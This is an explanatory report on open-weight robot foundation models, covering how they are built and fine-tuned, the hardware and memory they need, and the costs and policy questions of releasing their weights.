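# Open-weight AI models and who can build robots

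## What robot foundation models and open weights are

Robot foundation models are large AI models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The robot may be an arm on a table, a humanoid, a legged machine, a drone or a car. Since 2024, companies and research institutes have released several of these models for anyone to download, and small teams have started to build robots with them.

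Chad Brouze, a robotics undergraduate at the University of Michigan, was on one of those teams. At a hackathon co-hosted by Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing AI models, he and three others built a robot arm to pass tools to a car mechanic on spoken request. They had assembled the arm beforehand, and the rest took a day and a half, Newman writes in *How a robotics hackathon can get you building*. Their camera was a webcam balanced on a swivel chair, and the robot would not work properly if the chair moved.

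The team started with SmolVLA, a small robot model that Hugging Face publishes, rather than writing a program for picking up a screwdriver. They recorded examples of the task by steering the arm through it, then used free cloud computing credits to train the model further on those examples. A web app turned speech such as "pass me the screwdriver" into text, a common extra step because most models of this kind accept only written instructions. *VLAS* (2025) describes a robot model that has speech recognition built in, partly because a transcript loses information such as whose voice gave the order.

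The four had some experience. Brouze had trained open models before, and a master's student on the team could debug the hardware. But none of them had to create a model that could control robots, something only a well-funded laboratory could have done until recently.

### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

The team downloaded a file of numbers, the model's weights. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple processing units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit acts on another. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights determine what the model does with any input. SmolVLA has about 450 million of them. A larger model, π0 ("pi-zero") from the American company Physical Intelligence, has 3.5 billion, according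 to *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Hugging Face's robotics software.

Training starts with pretraining, which takes the most data and computing power. For the leading general-purpose models, pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Robot models are much smaller, but they often start from a general-purpose model that somebody else paid to pretrain. Fine-tuning then trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a particular job. A cheaper variant called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains only some small added matrices. A foundation model is one whose pretraining is broad enough that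 many people can adapt it to many jobs.

MolmoAct 2, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, is an example of a robot model built in stages. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoAct2*, started from the published version of Molmo 2, Ai2's general model for images and text, to avoid repeating its full training. Such general models are trained little on judging distances or free space, so the researchers trained Molmo 2 further on about 3.3 million examples of pointing, locating objects and comparing camera views. They then attached a second network that produces movements and trained the combined model on recordings of robots at work. Roboticists call the general model that a robot model is built on the backbone. A builder who downloads MolmoAct 2 and fine-tunes it adds one more stage of training without paying for the earlier ones.

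The recordings are called demonstrations. *Fine-tune SmolVLA for an SO-101 pick-and-place task on an NVIDIA DGX Spark*, a tutorial from the chip designer Arm, uses two small robot arms with matching joints. The reader moves the "leader" by hand, the "follower" copies it, and the computer records the follower picking up a vial and placing it in a rack. Each recording pairs the camera images with the arm's movements at each moment, and a line of text describes the task.

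### What goes in and what comes out

The most common type of robot foundation model is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. At each step it receives the current camera images and the instruction, and usually the positions of the robot's joints. It outputs numbers that control where the motors move. Most VLAs output a short sequence of movements at once, called an action chunk. MolmoAct 2 plans between 10 and 30 movements at a time, and the robot carries out all of them before the model receives new camera images.

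A model that learns from demonstrations learns the probability of each action, *a*, in a given situation, *s*, which Cadene and colleagues write as p(a|s). It needs a probability distribution because people do the same thing in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a model that learned the average of the two paths would drive the hand into the cup, while one that learned the distribution can pick one side and keep to it.

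Other designs include world action models, which predict future video of the scene together with the robot's movements. *CaPtain* (2026) differs more from a VLA. It uses an open model that calls ready-made functions instead of giving motor commands. There are 22 of these functions, plus one that ends the task. One takes a picture with depth, and another finds an object from a description in words. Physical actions count toward a fixed limit, but looking does not.

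Engineers have traditionally programmed robots differently. For the mechanic's helper, they would have written one module to find the wrench in the image, another to plan a path to it and a third to drive the motors, with equations describing the joints and the contact between gripper and steel. Cadene and colleagues point out that errors in one module carry over into the next, and that the equations simplify how objects touch and slide. The method suits a factory line, where conditions hardly vary, far better than a house. A learned controller replaces these modules with a single mapping from images to movements, and a builder teaches it a new task by recording new examples.

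Older methods are sometimes a better choice than machine learning. Bill Smart, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, says in *Open-Source Software Is Starting to Help Robots Think* (Jackie Snow, IEEE Spectrum, May 2026) that newcomers sometimes work on problems the field solved long ago. They may spend a week training a network to move a robot's hand from one point to another, when a few lines of code using decades-old methods would do.

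Not every learned controller is a foundation model. ACT, a popular small model with 52 million weights, can learn one task well from as few as 50 demonstrations, but it needs retraining whenever the conditions change. Developers hope that foundation models' skills will carry over. Ten days after Ai2 released MolmoAct 2, the software engineer Binh Pham won a San Francisco hackathon with a voice-controlled robot running on it. According to Ai2's *MolmoAct 2 shows what open models can unlock for robotics* (2026), the robot did jobs for which the model had no specific training, though this is the developer's own account of a satisfied user. How far skills carry over depends heavily on the embodiment, which is the robot's particular body, including its joints, grippers, cameras and control interface. MolmoAct 2 would need new demonstrations to control a humanoid, because it works without further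 training on only three setups: the cheap SO-100 arm, a pair of YAM arms and the Franka research arm.

### Degrees of openness

A developer can let builders use a model without giving them its weights. Such a hosted model runs on the developer's servers, and builders send it requests over a network. Two roboticists from Berkeley and Zurich connected a $120 arm to OpenAI's GPT-4o this way, and within four days they had it wiping up spilled liquid on a spoken command, heise online reported in *GPT-4o*. Their arm relies on a service that OpenAI can change or switch off.

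Other developers publish the weights and little else. For example, anyone who accepts the licence can download Meta's general-purpose model, Llama 4, but Meta supplies only the code for running it, not the code used to train it.

Physical Intelligence released the weights of π0 and software for fine-tuning it, and Hugging Face's LeRobot library contains another implementation. Physical Intelligence kept its own robot recordings private. This may hardly matter to someone who wants a working arm, since fine-tuning needs new demonstrations. It matters more to researchers because, as Fang and colleagues object, outsiders cannot reproduce such a model or properly extend it without the data and the full training procedure.

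MolmoAct 2 is fully open. Ai2 announced the weights in *MolmoAct 2* (2026) on 5 May, together with more than 700 hours of new two-armed demonstrations. On 28 May it added the training code and every dataset it had used. With enough computing power, an outsider can now repeat the training, or leave out part of the data and see what the robot can no longer do.

Llama 4, π0 and MolmoAct 2 are all open-weight models, which means only that anyone can download, run and modify their weights, whatever else the developer has published. Many people call such models "open source", but that name is disputed. In ordinary software, open source means that anyone may read, change and pass on the programmers' code, with few conditions. Weights fit that description badly because they are produced by training, as a finished program is produced from source code, and nobody can tell from them what data was used.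 Bengio and colleagues therefore call most published models open-weight. They add that Llama's licence restricts what users may do, which is a second reason not to call it open source.

One argument for a looser standard of "open source" is that people mostly modify models by fine-tuning them, and the weights are what they need for that. Even those who want a stricter standard disagree about which components a developer must publish, how much documentation is enough, and whether a licence may forbid certain uses. In robotics, the label is applied very broadly. The papers that introduced two early models, Octo and OpenVLA, have "open-source" in their titles, and both teams published their code and trained on public data. Snow's article uses the same word for Nvidia's robot models.

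### From shared plumbing to shared models

Sharing in robotics began with basic software. Before 2007, each laboratory wrote its own programs for passing data between a robot's parts, communicating with the hardware, building maps and planning paths. According to Snow, a team often spent a year or two on this before it reached the research it cared about. The Robot Operating System (ROS), which appeared that year, packaged those functions for everyone and became the standard. Despite its name, it is a software framework that runs on top of Linux. ROS gave a robot no skills, so someone still had to work out, for example, how a gripper should approach a wrench.

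Robots need recordings to learn skills, and no single laboratory had enough. In 2023 a large group of researchers released Open X-Embodiment, which pools demonstrations from dozens of laboratories and many kinds of robot. Fang and colleagues note that its parts differ in quality, in how they represent movements and in how accurately the text describes the task. Hugging Face started LeRobot in May 2024 and gave contributors a common format. The number of robot datasets on its site grew from 1,145 at the end of 2024 to more than 58,000 by May 2026. Many of the contributors are hobbyists and small groups with cheap arms.

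Models followed the data. University-led groups released the first widely used ones, Octo and OpenVLA, and companies soon joined in.

| Date | Model | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Octo | University-led group |
| June 2024 | OpenVLA | University-led group |
| February 2025 | π0 | Physical Intelligence |
| March 2025 | GR00T N1, for humanoids | Nvidia |
| June 2025 | SmolVLA | Hugging Face |
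| August 2025 | MolmoAct | Ai2 |
| Early 2026 | RynnBrain | Alibaba |
| February 2026 | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Xiaomi |
| May 2026 | MolmoAct 2 | Ai2 |

By December 2026 Runway, a company known for its video generators, had published a robot model too. The most capable robot models mostly remain closed. Fang and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the leading systems' weights, data and methods are all proprietary.

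On 3 September 2026, Yildirim reported in *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'* that Nvidia is buying Hugging Face, the main site for sharing these models, for $12.9 billion. The site hosts 3 million open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that it will stay open and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. Nvidia publishes its own robot models and sells the chips most people use to train such models, so other developers have reason to watch whether it keeps that promise.

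ROS saved robot builders from having to write the software that connects a robot's parts, and open weights may save them much of the work of training a model. The first question about these releases is how much money and time they save, and which costs remain.

The second is the control a developer gives up. The operator of a hosted model can monitor its use, fix it or shut it down. Bengio and colleagues stress that once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, and other people can train away the safeguards. Robot skills are also dual-use, meaning they can serve good or harmful ends. Software that lets a drone follow a cyclist to film a race could also let it follow someone to attack them. How much a release matters here depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow.

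The third question is whether governments should restrict the publication of weights, regulate the finished robot and the people who operate it, or leave open models alone and accept the risk for the sake of the benefits.

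## Turning a downloaded model into a robot's controller

The robot model OpenVLA began as a model for writing text. In 2023 Meta published Llama 2, a language model whose smallest version has 7 billion weights. Researchers connected that version to two networks that process images and trained the combined model to answer questions about pictures. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues then trained it on about 970,000 robot demonstrations from the Open X-Embodiment collection to produce OpenVLA. A builder who fine-tunes OpenVLA for a particular arm adds a fourth round of training.

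A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. Most later VLA developers have downloaded one as their backbone. Physical Intelligence started π0 from PaliGemma, a Google model with about 3 billion weights. Ai2 used the 4-billion-weight version of its own Molmo 2. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi started from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), the paper on its robot model. Such a backbone can already recognise a screwdriver and tell a red one from a blue one. Robot recordings alone could not teach this, because they show only a small fraction of the objects that appear in pictures on the web.

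### Adding movement without losing the backbone's skills

Training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A backbone trained only on robot recordings might learn to move an arm but lose the ability to recognise unusual objects. Developers guard against this by mixing the old kind of material with the new.

Xiaomi's researchers trained their model in two steps. They first trained the backbone on recordings that contain about 200 million timesteps (single moments of a recording), mixing in one example of images and text for every six robot examples. The backbone proposed several action chunks at once and gave each a score. Training corrected only the proposal closest to what the demonstrator had done, so the backbone could learn to pass an obstacle on the left in one proposal and on the right in another. The researchers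 then froze the backbone (stopped changing its weights) and trained a new network from scratch to produce the final movements. The combined model has 4.7 billion weights and still matches the original Qwen model on several tests of image understanding.

Fang and colleagues dealt with forgetting one stage earlier, when they taught Molmo 2 to judge distances and free space. They trained it for 20,000 steps on spatial examples with a little plain text, using 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They then trained it for another 1,500 steps on a mix of those examples and Molmo 2's original training data. They tried four proportions, and an even split gave the best balance between new skills and old ones. The model's average score on 13 tests of spatial and physical reasoning rose by 17 points to 63.8%.

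### Movements as tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary) at a time. The simplest way to make it control a robot is to turn movements into tokens. OpenVLA describes each movement with seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. It divides the range of each number into 256 equal bins and assigns each bin a token that Llama 2 rarely uses. If a hand can move up to 5 cm in either direction per step, each bin covers about 0.4 mm.

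Training is then the same as for text. The model learns to give a high probability to the token that matches the demonstration, which means making this loss small:

L = −Σᵢ log p(bᵢ | o, l, b₁, …, bᵢ₋₁)

Here bᵢ is the i-th movement token in the demonstration, o is the set of camera images and l is the written instruction. The symbol p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, given o, l and the earlier tokens, and Σᵢ sums the terms over all the tokens.

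This method needs no new network, and the model can represent two different ways around an obstacle as two likely tokens. But it is slow because a chunk of 50 movements with seven numbers each takes 350 tokens, which the model has to produce one after another. Newer tokenizers, the programs that convert between movements and tokens, compress the chunk first. Fang and colleagues trained one on millions of recordings from five embodiments, and it represents a second of movement as a short sequence of tokens. They published it because existing tokenizers were closed, poorly documented or tied to particular robots.

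### Flow matching

Most newer VLAs produce all the numbers in a chunk together. They start from random numbers and adjust them over a few steps until the numbers form a plausible movement. Flow matching is a way to train a network to make those adjustments.

For each training example, the computer takes a demonstrated chunk and a set of random numbers of the same size, and blends the two:

aₜ = (1 − t)ε + ta

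At t = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the demonstrated movement. The straight path from one to the other has the direction and length a − ε, and the network has to predict this from the blend. *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) gives the training objective that π0 and similar models share:

L = E[ ‖f(Z, aₜ, t) − (a − ε)‖² ]

- L is the loss, which training makes as small as possible.
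- E is the average over many demonstrations, random draws and values of t.
- a is the demonstrated chunk, a grid with one row per movement and one column per controlled joint or other part.
- ε is the noise, a grid of the same size filled from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
- t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the blend, and aₜ is the blend itself.
- Z is the information that the backbone has extracted from the images and the instruction.
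- f is the network in training. Its output is a velocity, meaning the direction and distance to travel.
- ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences.

For example, a chunk might consist of a single number. If the demonstrated value is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25, then the blend is −0.1 and the correct velocity is 1.2. A network that outputs 1.0 has a squared error of 0.04, and training adjusts its weights to reduce that error.

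When the robot is working, the controller has no demonstration to use as a target. It draws fresh noise, uses the network to predict a velocity, moves the numbers part of the way in that direction, and repeats the prediction and the move. Xiaomi's model does this five times per chunk.

The repeated steps keep the squared error from averaging the demonstrations, which would send the hand into the middle of the cup. Suppose −1 stands for passing the cup on the left and +1 for passing it on the right, and half of the demonstrators chose each side. At the start, nothing favors either side, so the predicted velocity points toward the middle. Halfway through, a blend with the value 0.4 has about an 83% chance of belonging to the right-hand path, so the predicted velocity pushes it further right. By the last step, it is close to one of the two paths.

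The movement network also needs information from the backbone. Fang and colleagues connected each layer of the movement network to the corresponding layer of the backbone, using intermediate results that the backbone computes anyway. In their comparisons, this worked better than passing on each layer's output. MolmoAct 2 uses both representations of movement. Its backbone works with tokens, and the attached network uses information from the backbone to generate smooth movements by flow matching.

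### Starting from video

A captioned photograph can teach a model what a glass is called, but very little about how it tips over. Developers of world action models therefore start with a backbone pretrained to predict how a scene changes over time, and then adapt it to output movements as well, as Nvidia's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* explains.

Runway's Praxis-1 is one of these models. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) describes it as a 27-billion-weight diffusion transformer, which turns noise into finished output in steps, much as flow matching does. It is also a mixture of experts, so only some of its weights are active for any one input.

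*FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a smaller open model of the same type from Black Forest Labs, a company known for image generators. The company pretrained the backbone on images, audio and above all video, then trained the model on video and movements together and fine-tuned it for a particular robot. Few of the examples in such training need to include robot commands. Nvidia reports in *Beyond VLAs* that it trained its open model Cosmos 3 on 767 million images, 348 million videos and 8 million examples with actions. Less than 1% of these examples therefore show what a command does.

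Designers also disagree about whether a model should predict video before movements or generate both at once, as Praxis-1 does. If the video comes first, a second network, called an inverse dynamics model, works out which movements would produce it. Stanford's *OpenWAM* is a framework for testing such choices with the same backbone and data. Its developers built it because existing systems differ in so many ways that comparing them shows little about any one choice. These differences also make it hard to assess claims that world action models are better than VLAs.

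The main objection to starting from video is that it shows what happened without the motor commands that caused it. A model trained on videos of people pouring tea still has to learn which joint movements tip a particular robot's hand. Runway does not dispute this, but argues that video can replace much of the expensive robot footage in pretraining. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) compared models pretrained on web video with models pretrained on footage of robots steered by people. After fine-tuning, the average placement errors were 16.1 cm and 16.0 cm, a difference well within the margin of error.

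That is useful evidence about which video to collect, but weaker evidence that video pretraining produces a good controller, because a robot that misses by 16 cm would put a mug beside the tray instead of on it. Both sets of models also needed fine-tuning. Predicting video also takes more processing while the robot is running. Black Forest Labs measured about 4.7 times as much processing per second of movement for a version of Cosmos 3 as for π0.5, a successor to π0.

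### Fitting the model to one robot

Whatever the backbone, a builder has to adapt the model to a particular robot and its surroundings. The builder first records demonstrations, varying whatever will vary in use, such as object positions and lighting. Each recording needs an accurate description of the task. Fang and colleagues found that many public recordings lack one, and that some contributors had left the placeholder "lerobot_test" where the instruction should be. Another large collection, DROID, contains idle stretches and failed attempts. A model trained on these may learn to pause or fail, so the researchers filtered both collections and rewrote the instructions.

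Next the builder matches the robot's inputs and outputs to what the model expects. The cameras should be in similar positions to those used in the earlier training, and the software must supply their images in the same order. Joint values must also use the same order and units. An output of 1.5 radians is about 86 degrees, but a robot whose software reads the number as degrees would hardly move. Some models output a target position and others a change from the current position. For the gripper, 1 may mean open or closed. Cameras and joint sensors also report at different moments, so Xiaomi's software puts their readings on a common timeline of 30 moments per second, using the nearest measurement from each sensor.

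The builder also has to normalise the movements, which means rescaling them so that joints with large and small ranges count equally in training. A common formula is

a′ = 2(a − q₁) / (q₉₉ − q₁) − 1

where a is the original value, a′ is the rescaled one, and q₁ and q₉₉ are the values below which 1% and 99% of the recorded movements fall. Nearly all the results lie between −1 and 1. If a joint's recorded range runs from −30 to 90 degrees, a position of 60 degrees becomes 0.5. The controller reverses the calculation before it sends a command. If a builder loads the numbers for another arm, with a range from −90 to 90 degrees, the same 0.5 becomes 45 degrees. The program reports no error, and the arm simply goes to the wrong place.

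Fine-tuning then uses the same objective as before, but only the new recordings. Xiaomi's researchers wanted the arm to keep moving while the model computed the next chunk, so they gave the model the movements already under way. Because successive movements resemble each other, the model could reduce its error by copying these and neglecting the camera images, a problem a builder could easily overlook. The researchers prevented the model from using the movements under way to predict the later movements in a chunk, which forced it to rely on the images again.

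Finally, the builder tests the robot and records more demonstrations of the situations where it fails. Even a robot that gets each chunk right 99% of the time completes a 50-chunk task only about 60% of the time if it never recovers from an error. The original recordings rarely show how to recover, because a skilled demonstrator seldom makes mistakes such as knocking the gripper against the rim of a box. The builder can put the robot in the position where it went wrong, steer it back on course and add the recording to the training set. The robot may need several rounds of testing and retraining.

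### Changing all the weights or only a few

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. This gives the model the most freedom to adapt, but it takes much more memory than the weights alone, because the usual training method also stores three numbers for each weight: the current correction and two running averages of earlier corrections.

Many developers therefore train only part of the model. By default, SmolVLA trains about 100 million of its 450 million weights and leaves most of the backbone alone. LoRA reduces the number further. To each chosen matrix of frozen weights, W, it adds the product of two thin matrices:

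W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The builder chooses r, which is called the rank. Full fine-tuning of this matrix trains d × k numbers, while LoRA trains r(d + k). For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 32, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers, about 1.6% of the 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. Training starts with B full of zeros, so at first the model behaves as it did when the builder downloaded it. After training, the builder can add BA to W, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

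BA can express only some of the possible changes to W. A low rank works if the robot needs only a modest adjustment of existing skills, but it might not be enough for a very different body. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues compared ways to fine-tune OpenVLA. LoRA at rank 32 trained 1.4% of the weights and reached a success rate of 68.2%, against 69.7% for full fine-tuning. It also cut the memory needed for training from about 163 GB to 60 GB, which fits on one data-centre chip. Training only the last layer gave a success rate of just 30.3%.

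For a model as large as Praxis-1, this difference may determine whether a small company can adapt it. Runway published code for both methods.

### Removing layers before fine-tuning

In the 2026 paper that sets out the flow-matching objective, researchers from VinUniversity in Vietnam and other institutions also found that many neighbouring layers in π0 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 do almost the same thing. They made the models smaller by removing the repeated layers, then fine-tuned what was left.

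To find them, the researchers ran a small set of robot examples through the model once and compared the output of each layer with that of the layer before it. Their measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(Hᵢ, Hⱼ) = ‖HⱼᵀHᵢ‖² / (‖HᵢᵀHᵢ‖ · ‖HⱼᵀHⱼ‖)

Hᵢ and Hⱼ are the outputs of two layers as tables of numbers, with each column shifted so that its average is zero. The raised T swaps a table's rows and columns, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. A result close to 1 means the second layer has changed very little. The researchers grouped such layers into blocks, always kept the first layer of each block, and removed the most repetitive of the rest.

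The abstract gives a 40–50% reduction in training time, but the measured reductions varied more widely. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, the time for 60,000 training steps fell 28% for π0 (from 15.5 to 11.2 hours) and 31% for GR00T N1.5 (from 10.7 to 7.4 hours). SmolVLA's training time fell 64%. On physical robots, the largest reduction was 48%.

The success rate of π0 on LIBERO fell only slightly, from 94.6% to 93.9%, although on the longest tasks it fell from 90.0% to 86.4%. With a tenth of the training data, the shortened model did better than the full one, at 84.6% against 77.7%. The researchers think that a smaller model is less able to memorise accidental details of a few recordings. They also tested GR00T N1.5 on ten physical tasks, where the average success rate rose from 73.5% to 75.9%. The rate on one task doubled from 15% to 30%, while on another it fell from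 75% to 60%. For a builder with about 100 demonstrations, the shortened model looks at least as good on average and is cheaper to train. The method requires access to the weights, because a builder can't remove layers from a hosted model.

### Praxis-1 on three partners' robots

Before the public release, Runway had three companies run Praxis-1 on their own machines. Noble Machines makes a legged humanoid for heavy lifting, Standard Bots makes a six-jointed industrial arm, and Ultra makes a two-armed packing station for warehouses. Runway says in its announcement that one set of weights adapted to these machines with light fine-tuning, but it gives no success counts for any of them.

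After learning from half an hour of examples, the humanoid picked up wooden planks one at a time and placed them in a container in 15 of 15 attempts. In 6 of 10 attempts, it also cleared a disordered pile of planks that were not in the examples. These figures appear in Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in the trade publication The Robot Report. O'Shei's *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (2026) draws on the same article and attributes the result to Runway, so nobody independent appears to have measured it.

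Thirty minutes is very little, and a humanoid is hard to control. But with only ten attempts, the true success rate on the pile could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. Le Fil Robotique also notes that Runway gave no cycle times. A robot that takes several minutes per plank would be of little use in a timber yard. One would expect the success rate to drop from the orderly task to the pile, because a short set of examples can show only some of the ways planks can lie across each other.

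Runway also fine-tuned Praxis-1 for Google's RT-1 robot, which was not in the model's training data. In the simulator SimplerEnv, the model succeeded in 80.0% of attempts, compared with 52.4% for Google's original controller, which dates from 2022 and is therefore easy to beat. Xiaomi's model reached 85.5% with the Google robot in one of the simulator's settings.

### How much training a builder avoids

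OpenVLA is the best case for calculating the saving, because its developers and Meta both published their computing time. Both figures are in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) on Nvidia's A100.

| Training | Data | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, smallest version | 2 trillion tokens of text | 184,320 |
| OpenVLA, robot pretraining | 970,000 demonstrations | 21,500 |
| OpenVLA, LoRA for one new task | 10 to 150 demonstrations | 10 to 15 |

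Adapting OpenVLA therefore takes 1,400 to 2,200 times less computing than its robot pretraining, or at least 13,000 times less if the language model's training is included. Full fine-tuning takes more computing than LoRA. The VinUniversity researchers say a typical run on LIBERO takes up to 20 hours on four A100s, or 80 GPU-hours, which is still about 270 times less than OpenVLA's robot pretraining.

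The number of demonstrations saved is less predictable because it depends on the task. Physical Intelligence pretrained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, then fine-tuned it on about 5 hours of recordings for the simplest tasks and 100 hours or more for the hardest. The fine-tuning data therefore amounted to between 0.05% and about 1% of the pretraining data.

Xiaomi's researchers needed far more data for two jobs that require both hands and a fine touch. They recorded people steering the robot for 338 hours to take apart Lego structures and for 400 hours to fold towels. If recorded at 30 timesteps per second, these sessions would make up about 40% of the robot data they trained the model on. One person steering the robot for eight hours a day would need 92 working days to produce them.

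## What a builder still needs besides the model

A builder with a free model still has to record demonstrations and buy a robot and a computer that can run the model fast enough. After that, the builder has to keep the robot working as its surroundings change.

### The machine

The SO-101, successor to the SO-100, is a small, open-design robot arm for hobbyists. Hugging Face's assembly guide, *SO-101*, links to a parts list and 3D printing instructions. A vendor's guide, Robotics Center's *SO-101 Robot Arm*, lists the parts at about $122 for one arm and about $230 for a leader and a follower. RCDrone, a reseller, sells a ready-made kit of motors and electronics for the pair for $312, listed as *SO-ARM101 Robot Arm Servo Motor Kit Pro for LeRobot*. None of these prices includes the printed parts. The arm lifts about 500 grams, so it can handle a vial or a sock but not a full bottle of wine.

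XLeRobot is a household robot that carries such arms on an IKEA cart. Its designer estimates that the parts cost about $660 if builders use their own laptop for the computing. Fang and colleagues say their two-armed research station costs under $6,000. It consists of two YAM arms, three depth cameras, a mount and a table, all of which anyone can buy.

Humanoids cost more, but less than one might expect. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the G1, from the Chinese company Unitree, at nearly $10,000. The Berkeley Humanoid Lite, which builders assemble themselves, costs about $5,000, according to The Industrial Brain's newsletter article *Why Doesn't Physical AI Have Its Linux Moment?*

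### Fitting the model into memory

A computer normally holds all of a model's weights in memory while the robot is working. The space they take is

M = n × b / 8

where M is the memory in gigabytes (GB), n is the number of weights in billions and b is the number of bits per weight, usually 16. A model with 7 billion weights, such as OpenVLA, therefore needs 14 GB, and the 27-billion-weight Praxis-1 needs 54 GB. Praxis-1 uses only some of its weights for any one input, but this saves no memory because the next input may need the others. Camera images, intermediate results and the operating system take up more space.

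OpenVLA does not fit on Huawei's Ascend 310B, a 12 GB chip that Zhou and colleagues tested. An ordinary processor can keep part of a large model on disk, but disk reads are so slow that the model runs less than once a second.

Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory needed to a quarter, or 13.5 GB for a model the size of Praxis-1. That would just fit on the Jetson T2000, the smallest of Nvidia's new robot computers. It has 16 GB of memory, according to Connect Tech, a company that sells Jetson equipment. The rounding changes the robot's movements slightly, so the builder has to test the robot again.

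Jayaraj (2026) notes in *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment* that Physical Intelligence's software for its π models needs more than 8 GB of memory to run a model, but 22.5 GB to fine-tune it with LoRA and 70 GB to fine-tune it fully. A builder can rent a large chip for training and put a smaller one on the robot.

### The price of an on-board computer

Many robots carry a Jetson, one of Nvidia's small computers for machines. In July 2026 Nvidia raised the price of the developer kit for its fastest model, the AGX Thor, from $3,499 to $5,499, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*. The entry-level Orin Nano Super kit went from $249 to $399. The Thor kit now costs almost as much as the two-armed station, and Ai2 does not mention a computer when describing the station's parts.

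Nvidia did not explain the increase. In February, however, it had raised the price of the DGX Spark, a desktop computer, and blamed a memory shortage (*2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement*). One robot builder wrote in the forum thread *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%* that some Jetson boards now cost too much for students and hobbyists. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia has also announced two cheaper Thor boards, the T2000 and T3000.

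A builder can use other hardware. Zhou and colleagues timed π0 on five devices. The table gives their measurements, the July prices for the two Jetson kits, and the researchers' prices for the rest.

| Device | Memory | Price | Time per action chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 24 GB | $3,500 | 102 ms |
| Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor | 128 GB | $5,499 | 246 ms |
| Intel Arc Pro B60 | 24 GB | $599 | 307 ms |
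| Huawei Ascend 310P | 48 GB | $1,030 | 818 ms |
| Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | $3,499 | 921 ms |

Intel's card is nearly as fast as the Thor and costs about a ninth as much. But it is a desktop graphics card, so it needs a PC, and it used five times as much energy as the Thor in the same test. It suits an arm bolted to a workbench better than a walking robot that runs on a battery. A mobile robot can also send its camera images to a computer elsewhere, but it then depends on a steady wireless connection, and the owner may not want pictures of a home or factory to leave the robot.

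### Keeping up with the robot

The model has to produce the next action chunk before the robot finishes the current one. If a chunk contains H movements and the robot carries out f per second, the model has H/f seconds. MolmoAct 2 plans 30 movements at a time for the YAM arms, which carry out 30 per second, so it has one second.

On an H100, a data-centre chip that few robots could carry, Ai2 measured about 180 ms per chunk for MolmoAct 2 and 6,700 ms for the original MolmoAct. If each chunk keeps the arms moving for one second, MolmoAct 2 has the next one ready well in time, while the original would leave the arms standing still for almost six seconds between chunks. A version of MolmoAct 2 that estimates depth before it moves takes 790 ms, which is only just fast enough. These timings are for chunks of ten movements.

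*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models on two computers small enough for a robot, the Jetson AGX Thor and AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395. MolmoAct 2 has two ways of producing movements, and testing both made 19 configurations. To keep up with a simulated arm that makes 20 movements per second, a model could take at most 50 ms for each movement in the chunk it produced. Only 10 of the 19 configurations managed this on the Jetson, and 9 on the AMD chip.

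MolmoAct 2 took 553 ms to produce ten movements on the Jetson, narrowly missing the time limit, and 459 ms on the AMD chip, narrowly meeting it. Using CUDA graphs cut its time on the Jetson to 288 ms. This technique records a long series of small calculations once and replays it, so the processor doesn't have to start each one separately. A chunk of 30 movements would take longer than ten, but the YAM arms allow a full second for it, so a Jetson Thor could probably control them.

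Model size explained at most 15% of the variation in speed. The number of steps a model needs to produce its movements mattered much more. Before the speed-up, Xu and colleagues found that MolmoAct 2's time on the Jetson was close to

T = 162 + 38N

where T is the time in milliseconds and N is the number of flow-matching steps. Ten steps take about 540 ms, and five would take about 350 ms, though fewer steps may make the movements less accurate. VLA-0, a model that writes its movements as ordinary digits, had to produce 208 tokens one after another and took 6.3 seconds for eight movements. A version of OpenVLA with twice as many weights produces all eight together and took a quarter of a second.

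Faster arithmetic would hardly shorten a flow-matching step, because each step involves little calculation but requires the computer to read all the weights of the movement network again. In an optimised version of π0.5, these weights take up 322 MB. The Jetson can read 273 GB per second, so reading them takes at least 1.2 ms of the 1.9 ms that the researchers measured for each step.

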